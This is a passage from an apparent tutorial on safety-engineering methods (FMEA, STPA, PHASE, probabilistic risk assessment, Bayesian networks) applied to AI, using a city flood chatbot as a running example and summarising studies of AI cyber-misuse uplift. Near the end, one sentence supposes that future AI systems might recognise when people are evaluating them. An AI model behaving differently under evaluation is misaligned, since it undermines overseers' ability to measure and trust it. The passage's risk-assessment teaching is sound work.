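| RPN | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 | 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 |

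### Why equal scores can mislead

By this calculation, a failure that could drown someone has the same priority as one that mostly annoys people. The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3, when the scale only establishes that it is worse.

A small change in either severity score would also break the tie. If the team had scored the driver's injury 10, the product would be 120 and wrong answers would come first. If it had instead scored the resident's wait 4, the product would be 144 and slow answers would come first. Either change would keep the two severities in the same order, with no change in the chatbot or the flood.

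Occurrence scores distort the comparison too. Suppose that a 3 stands for one answer in 100,000 and a 6 for one in 100. With 20,000 questions per flood, the chatbot would give one wrong answer about a closed road every five floods and 200 slow answers in each flood. The real frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000 but the scores differ only by a factor of two, which understates the relative risk of slow answers. The severity scores probably understate the gap between a death and a short wait by even more, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the number 108 whether the two errors cancel out.

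A team can also lower an RPN without making anyone safer. If staff check every answer about roads the morning after the system gives it, they might reduce the detection score from 4 to 2 and halve the RPN to 54, but the driver will already have reached the underpass. Detection should therefore count only if it comes early enough to prevent the harm.

Fifteen sets of scores multiply to 108, with severities ranging from 2 to 9, so the team should look at severity separately, as with DREAD. It may also need to split a failure mode whose severity depends on the situation. A slow answer about whether a shelter takes dogs deserves a severity of 3, but a slow answer to someone with water coming under the door might deserve an 8. If the team has real probabilities, it can combine them in fault trees and event trees instead of multiplying scores.

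### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

A handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed STPA, describes accidents in which no component failed. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove these cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

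An engineer who studied each part separately would probably have found nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. They instead treat safety as a control problem, and their method has four steps.

First, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can involve anything that stakeholders value, and a hazard must describe the system as a whole, not one component. For the chatbot, a short version might be:

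- **L-1:** Someone dies or suffers an injury.
- **L-2:** Residents stop trusting the city's warnings.
- **H-1:** The service presents a closed road as open (L-1, L-2).
- **H-2:** The service sends people to a shelter that cannot take them (L-1, L-2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a cause. A team that lists "the refresh is slow" as a hazard may overlook other reasons for a wrong answer. The team then restates each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the service must not present a closed road as open". It should also write a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that the city must notice the wrong answer and warn everyone who received it. The chatbot can't currently meet this second constraint because it can't reach a resident who has closed the page.

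Second, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller takes control actions, receives feedback, and has a process model, which is its understanding of the current situation. A controller may be a person, a department or a piece of software, and others don't always obey it.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Roads department | Issues a closure notice | Calls from the police, water gauges |
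| Staff member on call | Corrects a notice, deletes a report, pins a warning, switches the chatbot off | Message logs, complaints, emails from the roads department |
| Chatbot | Tells residents whether a road is open | Nothing about what drivers do next |
| Driver | Drives on or turns back | The chatbot's answer, a barrier, the sight of water |

Third, the team looks for ways each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it is dangerous, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. The table applies these possibilities to two staff actions.

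| Problem | Correcting a notice | Pinning a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Staff leave up a notice that the flooded underpass is open | Staff pin nothing when a flood wall fails |
| Dangerous action | Staff close the wrong underpass in the records and reopen the flooded one | Staff name one district, and people elsewhere assume that they are safe |
| Wrong time or order | Staff correct the notice after drivers have set off | Staff announce an escape route before the police have cleared it |
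| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a correction is a single act | Staff remove the warning while the underpass is still under water |

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of problem, the action, the context and the hazard. The late correction becomes "the staff member on call corrects a notice too late when the underpass has flooded and drivers are asking about it (H-1)". The context is essential because engineers would never design a system to take an action that was always unsafe.

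Fourth, the team works out how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the underpass floods at 02:00. The police tell the roads department at 02:10, the department emails the chatbot's staff at 02:25, the person on call corrects the notice at 02:40, and the chatbot's collection refreshes at 02:45. For 45 minutes, the chatbot tells drivers that the road is open, even though each step would have met a fifteen-minute target.

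The correction might also come too late because the person on call is waiting for a manager's permission or doesn't know that the notice is wrong. Leveson and Thomas also include cases where a controller does the right thing but it has no effect. For example, the person might save the correction at 02:05 without realising that the software has rejected it.

The remedy depends on the scenario. For the chain of messages, the city could set one time limit for the whole chain or let the police mark roads as closed directly. A thirty-minute limit on the age of notices would also help. If the last notice dates from 01:50, the chatbot would stop calling the underpass open at 02:20, which shortens the dangerous period from 45 minutes to 20. But someone would then have to reconfirm the open roads every half hour all night, or the chatbot would soon have no valid information about them.

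STPA has no equivalent of the RPN and doesn't estimate likelihood. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but this helps little when most of the chatbot's results lead to L-1. The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to study AI coding agents inside a company that develops AI. They chose it over FMEA because FMEA is less suited to risks from interactions between components. They acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Because the control structure is drawn as a diagram, a second team can at least see where it disagrees with the first.

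### An early test on image generators

In their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image models. To learn how people build and use these models, they held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated the models. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three scopes, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

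| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrating the model into a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both methods produced 47 items in total. The content of the items is a better basis for comparing the methods than the count, because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete and a single item can be trivial or serious.

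In the first scope, engineers filter the training data to remove sensitive records, adult content and text that isn't in English. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten concerned image quality or how well an image matched its description. One of the twelve was that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished product might not recognise the language used by artists from those groups. The researchers found this problem using both methods and had not seen it widely discussed before.

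STPA also revealed problems between teams that a test of the model alone would miss. In the first scope, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. In the second, the product team adjusted the image model but never saw the results from its output filters, because another team had designed the filters.

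The difference is partly due to how the researchers set up the FMEA. For the first scope, they listed only the filtering steps. If they had included "deliver the requirements" as a step, late delivery would have been an obvious failure mode. Skilled analysts could find such problems with FMEA too, but STPA makes it harder to leave the teams out, because the analyst has to decide who controls what before looking for anything unsafe.

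The third scope covered a film-maker who uses an image generator to make a storyboard for a client. The FMEA mostly identified practical difficulties, such as poor images or a product that rejects the film-maker's own language. The STPA also considered the client, who might describe the audience wrongly or explain the video's purpose too late.

None of the study's authors had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they relied on what people told them instead of working with the development teams. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours per scope, not counting the workshops and interviews. At that rate, one FMEA and one STPA of the flood chatbot would take about three working days, which four people with other duties could probably manage once a year.

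### What practitioners thought of the methods

For their 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies, most of them researchers, analysts or managers, what they thought of FMEA and STPA. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with examples such as a car tyre, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes. Their answers were first impressions, and nobody had tried either method at work.

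The interviewees mostly welcomed the structure, since their own assessments varied from project to project. Several liked that STPA starts with harm to people. They noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people and a system interact, so it needs someone who already understands the setting. One ethicist similarly warned that, in STPA, any diagram of control and feedback would replace social relationships with inadequate stand-ins.

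Scoring was also difficult. One researcher said it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. An occurrence score given with that much uncertainty is a guess, but readers can't tell that from the RPN.

The biggest obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and it was often unclear who was responsible for a dataset or had the authority to fix a problem. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person. The city has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an STPA shows that the roads department sends its emails too late, the chatbot's four staff can't order it to send them earlier.

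### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned this work into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it by applying STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a human decision, and text-to-image models for storyboards.

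PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry them out. In the first step, they consider social losses, such as the loss of privacy or creativity, as well as injury and poor performance. They also draw the boundary of the analysis around the work of building and using the system instead of around the model, because developers can choose the training data but have limited control over what a model learns from it.

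The sepsis model shows why this boundary matters. It is meant to warn doctors before they suspect an infection, but some of the hospital's data, such as certain test results, exist only because a doctor already suspected one. A model trained on these data could learn to recognise the doctors' suspicion instead of the disease. It might then score well in testing but fail to give an early warning. As with the healthcare model that used spending as a stand-in for illness, spotting this problem takes both social and technical knowledge.

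In the second step, analysts allow for roles that change. The sepsis warning is only advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model controls part of their work, and the diagram should show this. The chatbot would likewise control part of the bus drivers' work if the city told them to follow its information about roads.

The third step changes least, though whether an action is unsafe often depends more on social context than on technical timing. In the fourth step, PHASE adds scenarios in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards. For example, the supplier of the chatbot's language model might release an update that lets the chatbot read photographs. Residents would start sending pictures of flooded streets before anyone had decided whether the chatbot should judge the depth of the water.

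The guideline also includes a worked example about COMPAS, software that predicts for courts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge might enter incorrect information, and this could go unnoticed partly because COMPAS returns a score with no indication of the quality of the data. The flood chatbot has the same weakness if it answers as confidently from a two-hour-old notice as from a new one.

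The evidence for PHASE comes mainly from its developers, who tested it on three cases and with students in a graduate course. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that the concepts of control and feedback are poorly suited to describing shared decisions. This may be a larger problem for a neighbourhood deciding together whether to leave than for an insulin pump.

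### Using language models to assist the analysis

Both methods take time and expertise, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, did this for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Identifying hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated one result, that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

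Fifty hazards is still five times the upper limit that Leveson and Thomas suggest, and some of them aren't hazards in the handbook's sense. One is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring, which is a proposed solution written as a problem. Hong and colleagues kept people in charge of merging the hazards and choosing the remedies. Their example supports that decision, because a language model can produce suggestions far faster than four city employees can read them.

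Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool for completing and tracking such analyses, described in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They report high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. This is evidence that a language model can do routine parts of the work, but comparing its output with existing analyses can't show whether it would find anything their creators missed.

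The most recent work is on how the tools themselves fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) note that a language model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which prompt produced which result. They applied STPA to their own tool and derived rules from the results. On 20 test cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rules about how to write an analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

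Their tool also makes it harder to skip a type of problem. For every control action, the software creates a space for each of the four types, and the language model has to fill it or explain why that type doesn't apply. The flood chatbot's control structure has seven control actions, which makes 28 spaces. But the language model also writes the control structure, and the software has no similar check for that step. If the model leaves out the roads department, the software creates no spaces for the department's actions, and the finished analysis still looks complete.

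With language models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Comparing the lists was also hard, because an early version counted different names for the same controller as complete disagreement. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent early jump in how many of the rules the tool could rediscover disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness removed. A city that uses such a tool should run it more than once and have someone who has worked a night shift during a flood read the results.

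### The objection that AI borrowed the methods without their conditions

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have adopted the terms and methods of safety engineering without the conditions that make them work. Her main example is FMEA, which comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. Software fails systematically, because a mistake in its design produces the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

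The chatbot's fifteen-minute refresh is a systematic fault of this kind. How often it produces a wrong answer depends on how fast the water rises and when people ask. A backup copy, a standard remedy for hardware that wears out, would not help because both copies would give the same wrong answer.

Khlaaf is right about the occurrence score, which is another reason to distrust the RPN. Language models are partly random, so the city could estimate an error rate by asking questions repeatedly, but that rate would apply only to that version of the model and that kind of question. Her objection is weaker against the rest of FMEA. Rismani and colleagues found their 22 failure modes in data processing by asking how each step could go wrong, without using any failure rates.

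Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components within a broader assessment, but considers STPA or similar techniques necessary for behaviour that emerges from interactions. Her template records severity and frequency separately. For example, a skin-cancer classifier that may miss tumours on darker skin is coded 2B, for "critical" and "probable". A code like this would have distinguished the chatbot's two failures.

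Khlaaf also objects to how AI researchers use the word "safety". Many of them use it to mean that a system does what people intend, but in safety engineering it means that the system doesn't harm its surroundings. A system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still cause harm. For example, a chatbot that sends every driver down the one open road has followed its instructions, even if the resulting traffic jam blocks ambulances. Khlaaf warns that the language of safety can give people false confidence when it isn't backed by rigorous work.

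Engineers also normally assess a system for a specific use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. A general-purpose language model isn't limited to one use, and the practitioners in the 2022 interviews doubted that FMEA or STPA would work without a defined application. Khlaaf proposes specifying an operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the conditions under which a system should work properly.

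For the chatbot, this could be "questions about roads and shelters within the city during a declared flood, answered from notices less than thirty minutes old". The city's team could then assess the chatbot without assessing everything the underlying language model can do. But residents won't read the description, and someone will ask whether tap water is safe to drink. So the city has to enforce the limits in the software, for example by referring such questions to the telephone line, and check whether people still get around them.

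### When people disagree about what counts as harm

Engineers developed these methods for harms that nobody disputes, such as plane crashes, but harms from AI are often more contested. One failure mode in the text-to-image study was that an artist might choose a picture that could hurt its audience. Rismani and colleagues point out that this may not be a failure, since some political art is meant to provoke.

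The flood chatbot raises similar disagreements. If it warns early that the old town may flood, residents have more time to move their belongings, but shops lose a day's trade if no flood follows. The shopkeepers would add "loss of income from false warnings" to the list of losses, while the emergency services might refuse because they fear that the team would then delay warnings. Neither FMEA nor STPA can settle this disagreement, but the choice affects the whole analysis because an early warning can count as an unsafe control action only if the shopkeepers' loss is on the list.

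Rismani and colleagues reply that PHASE at least makes the disagreement visible. Analysts have to write down the losses first, so others can see what is missing and object. That is an advantage over FMEA, where a severity score can hide a judgement about whose losses matter. But it only works if the people affected see the list, and interviewees in the 2022 study worried that the people taking part were often too much alike.

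Some disagreements are about whether a system should exist. The 2022 paper gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. Using FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer but would not resolve the objection that nobody should automate this task. The flood chatbot is less controversial, though some residents may think the city should spend the money on a second person for the telephone line. The city should settle that question before it starts an STPA, because the analysis will identify many ways to improve the chatbot but won't give a reason to choose the telephone line instead.

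## Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is

FMEA scores rank the flood chatbot's failures but don't estimate how many people those failures are likely to hurt. Analysts can estimate that with probabilistic risk assessment. They break a harm into events, estimate the probability of each and combine these estimates into a figure with a real unit, such as injuries per season. The city can then compare the chatbot with other ways of informing residents.

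### Counting injuries from wrong answers

The team makes a first estimate by multiplying five illustrative inputs. It does the same for a static web page where staff list closed roads by hand.

| Input | Chatbot | Static page |
|---|---|---|
| Floods per season | 2 | 2 |
| Route questions per flood | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of wrong answers that residents act on | 0.2 | 0.2 |
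| Chance of serious injury per wrong answer acted on | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Expected serious injuries per season** | **0.12** | **0.04** |

Over a season, the chatbot gives 600 wrong answers about routes, and residents act on 120 of them. If one in every thousand answers acted on leads to a serious injury, that is 0.12 injuries per season, or about one every eight seasons. This estimate is much higher than the earlier figure of 1 in 250 per flood because it includes wrong answers from every cause, not only the delay in refreshing notices.

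The chatbot's uplift is the risk it adds compared with not having it. Here that is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 injuries a season, or one extra injury every twelve or thirteen seasons. The comparison assumes that residents trust the chatbot and the page equally. If they acted on the page's errors three times as often as on the chatbot's, the uplift would disappear. The comparison also ignores residents who can't find their street on the page and drive off without any information.

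Doubling any input doubles the result, so the important question is how wrong each input could be. The team can measure the error rate fairly well. If 15 of 500 test questions get a wrong answer, the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%, which gives 0.08 to 0.20 injuries. Nobody has measured the chance of injury, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower:

| Chance of injury per wrong answer acted on | Chatbot | Static page | Uplift |
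|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Another thousand test questions would therefore improve the estimate less than finding out what drivers do when they reach the water.

An average also doesn't show how severe a single accident could be. One injured driver every eight seasons averages about 0.12 injuries a season, and so does a minibus accident that injures twelve people once every hundred seasons. The rescue service would prepare differently for each, so the team should estimate the chance of a large accident separately.

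### Fault trees and event trees

The injury calculation follows one path through an event tree. Analysts start such a tree with a failure, here a wrong answer, and add a branch for each possible next event. The driver may ignore the answer, meet a barrier, turn back at the water or drive in. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path.

In a fault tree, analysts start with the harm and work back to its causes. The attack tree for the planted report had the same shape, but a fault tree also includes accidents and usually has probabilities. Where several events must all happen, analysts use an AND gate and multiply the events' probabilities. Where any one event is enough, they use an OR gate, multiply the chances that each event does *not* happen, and subtract the product from 1.

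Suppose that in a given flood, the notice about the underpass has a 0.10 chance of arriving late, the language model has a 0.05 chance of misreading it, and the chatbot has a 0.02 chance of repeating a false report. The chance that at least one of these happens and produces a wrong answer is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.16. If there is also a 0.25 chance that nobody has put up a barrier, the chance of both a wrong answer and an unguarded underpass is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, or one flood in 25.

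The aerospace industry took up probabilistic risk assessment during the Apollo programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The nuclear industry followed with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. The 2026 paper grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

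### Bayesian networks and FAIR

Multiplying 0.16 by 0.25 assumes that wrong answers and missing barriers are unrelated. They probably aren't, because the roads department is responsible for both notices and barriers, and a bad flood can overwhelm it. A Bayesian network, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised in the 1980s, can represent this link. Each node in the network is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. With illustrative numbers:

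| | Department copes | Department overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Chance of no barrier | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Across all floods, the chance of a wrong answer is still 0.16 and that of a missing barrier is still 0.25. But the chance of both is now 0.8 × 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.48 × 0.65 = 0.072, nearly twice the fault tree's result.

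The network also works backwards from evidence. If the police find no barrier at the underpass, the chance that the department is overwhelmed rises from 0.2 to 0.52, and the chance of a wrong answer from 0.16 to about 0.29. The person on call could then reasonably pin a warning without waiting for a notice.

Analysts can update their inputs in a similar way, by treating expert judgement as a starting belief and combining it with limited data, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes. Suppose the city's advisers think residents act on 20% of wrong answers, and the team gives this opinion the weight of 50 observations. After a flood, a sociologist interviews 100 residents who received wrong answers and finds that 35 acted on them. The new estimate is (10 + 35) ÷ (50 + 100) = 0.30, which raises the expected injuries from 0.12 to 0.18.

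Cybersecurity specialists often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) to estimate how often attackers try something, how likely an attempt is to cause a loss and how large the loss would be. If residents send eight false reports a season, one in four gets past the staff and each of those costs $2,000 to correct, the expected loss is $4,000 a season. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the chance that an attempt causes a loss, so a joint team has a third meaning of the word to track. Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models leave out dependencies between variables, and that the framework assumes human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

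### Which assumptions fail for general-purpose AI

A nuclear engineer can estimate the risk of an accident by listing a plant's pumps and valves, looking up how often each type fails and combining the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this method doesn't work for general-purpose AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system's behaviour can also change with each new version, so past failures may reveal little about future ones. The system may also meet its objective in ways its designers never considered, which no list of known failures would include.

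AI failures are also harder to count than mechanical failures such as a pump stopping, because a chatbot's wrong answer can read just like a correct one. The lack of a defined use is a problem here, as it is for FMEA and STPA.

These problems are smaller for the flood chatbot, which is supposed to answer questions about roads and shelters in one city. The team can treat the language model as a single component and measure how often it gets routes wrong, as long as they repeat the test after every update. The model's supplier can't do this for every way customers might use the model.

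### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI systems. Their framework, PRA for AI, comes with a workbook in which assessors record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning.

Assessors start with aspects of the system instead of a list of well-known dangers. These fall into four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as send messages) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider how both competence and incompetence could create a hazard. The chatbot may garble a closure notice if it writes badly, but if it writes well, it can make a neighbour's false report sound like an official announcement. A test for writing errors would miss that second danger.

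Assessors then trace risk pathways forwards from a possible cause and backwards from a harm. They might start with the chatbot's fluent style and see that it could lead a driver to trust a false report. Or they might start with a family stranded outside a full shelter and find that nobody updates the number of free places after midnight.

Next, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the resulting ten-level scale, on which severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. They also give the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

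P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

For the false report, illustrative values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give a chance of 1 in 1,000 per season.

Broad bands are useful when evidence is weak, because an assessor who can't choose between 0.1 and 0.2 may still be confident that the answer isn't 0.001. But they can mislead near their edges. If a band runs from 0.1 to 1, the estimate of 0.12 injuries for the chatbot falls in the same band as 0.9, while 0.09 falls in the band below. Assessors should therefore note when an estimate is close to an edge.

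Finally, the workbook combines the estimates into a report card that shows the risk level for each group of aspects. Murray and colleagues consider the approach systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That would be a problem for the city's team of four.

### Murray and colleagues' six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, developed a method that examines fewer scenarios in more detail. They tested it on cyberattacks in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

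**Choosing scenarios.** Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The researchers kept nine of the 560 combinations their categories allowed, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. In one, a group of about ten criminals breaks into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, steals and encrypts data, and demands a ransom.

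**Building the risk model.** They write each scenario as a product:

Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances that the criminals complete each step, such as getting in, finding the valuable data and copying it. Where attackers can try several techniques for the same step, the analysts use an OR gate, which counts the step as completed if any of the techniques works. The threat-actor profiles described earlier help analysts estimate the first two factors.

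They then estimate the baseline, which is the risk without significant help from AI. No register of ransomware gangs exists, so they assume that 700 criminals and groups rent ransomware from its developers. They narrow these to 200 groups of the right size, then to the 40% that attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that exploit software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

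They estimated each group's attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from the staff time needed, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000, so the baseline is very uncertain even before accounting for AI.

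To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. They tested only one person, but the test costs almost nothing and the city could easily copy it.

**Choosing indicators.** There is little direct data on how much AI helps criminals, so the researchers use indicators such as benchmark scores. For the cyber scenarios, they chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Two of the nine scenarios depend on deceptive emails, but neither benchmark tests how well a system can deceive people, so estimators had to infer this from its hacking ability.

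**Estimating the uplift.** Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The researchers ask the specialists to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The specialists then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group is to break in if it uses that system. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After a group discussion, they can revise their answers.

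The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each specialist had to make 50 estimates.

**Combining the estimates.** The researchers turn each answer into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that shows which values are more or less likely. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as damage in dollars, they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is:

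mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for each factor from that factor's curve, calculates the total harm, and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

The flood chatbot's injury estimate shows why a best guess isn't enough. Suppose a river-rescue worker thinks the chance of injury is most likely 1 in 2,000, but could be close to zero or as high as 1 in 250. Treating those extremes as the limits of a PERT curve gives a mean of (0 + 4 × 0.0005 + 0.004) ÷ 6 = 0.001, the value in the first table. Using the best guess alone would have halved the estimate of expected injuries to 0.06.

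*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. For example, a rescue worker who pulled someone from the underpass last spring may overestimate the danger, so the team should also ask people who have watched hundreds of drivers turn back.

### What the cyber application found

Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage compared with the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. A factor that contributed a lot to the increase in one scenario could be insignificant in another, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Those systems are now well out of date. They estimate that the risk would be significantly higher still with a future system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

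These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. The nine specialists assessed only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five security professionals. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. In this scenario, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

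AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the language model's explanations were that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because the model also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

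The human estimates had problems too. One specialist apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Specialists should probably have reported wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine specialists.

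Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful. Even the comparisons need caution, since the finding for seven of nine scenarios mostly reflects one language model's judgement. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues also points out that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, especially if future systems recognise that people are evaluating them.

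The risk models also leave out how defenders might respond, for example by using AI to find and repair the same flaws. This omission probably makes the estimates too high, but the limited treatment of rare, extremely costly attacks probably makes them too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to calculate how likely it is that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. AI developers' safety policies often set a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" for attackers without defining it. The researchers propose breaking each threshold into measurable variables and linking them in a network.

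Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how much of the work AI can automate and how many attacks occur. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages from an automated system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, but only 12% for ordinary phishing. This result could inform the variable for tailored messages.

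Other data are harder to use. An industry group's count of phishing attacks roughly quadrupled from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI. Jackson and colleagues present the phishing network as an illustration and don't calculate a risk from it.

They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. Monte Carlo simulation can also use expert estimates, though. Murray and colleagues ran it on such estimates and represented their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so analysts can combine the two methods.

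Large networks also need many estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so it is hard to represent threat shifting, where the burglar adapts to the city's checks and the city then has to change them again.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by asking specialists whether its structure makes sense, looking for missing variables, comparing its results with other measures of risk and checking whether it predicts later incidents. The last test is the most convincing because designers can be satisfied with a network that is wrong. The city could set up its network with data from past floods, then check whether it predicts the number of wrong answers in the next flood.

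### Common thresholds for AI developers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of comparing developers' thresholds. In the policies it examines, OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm a model could cause. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber category.

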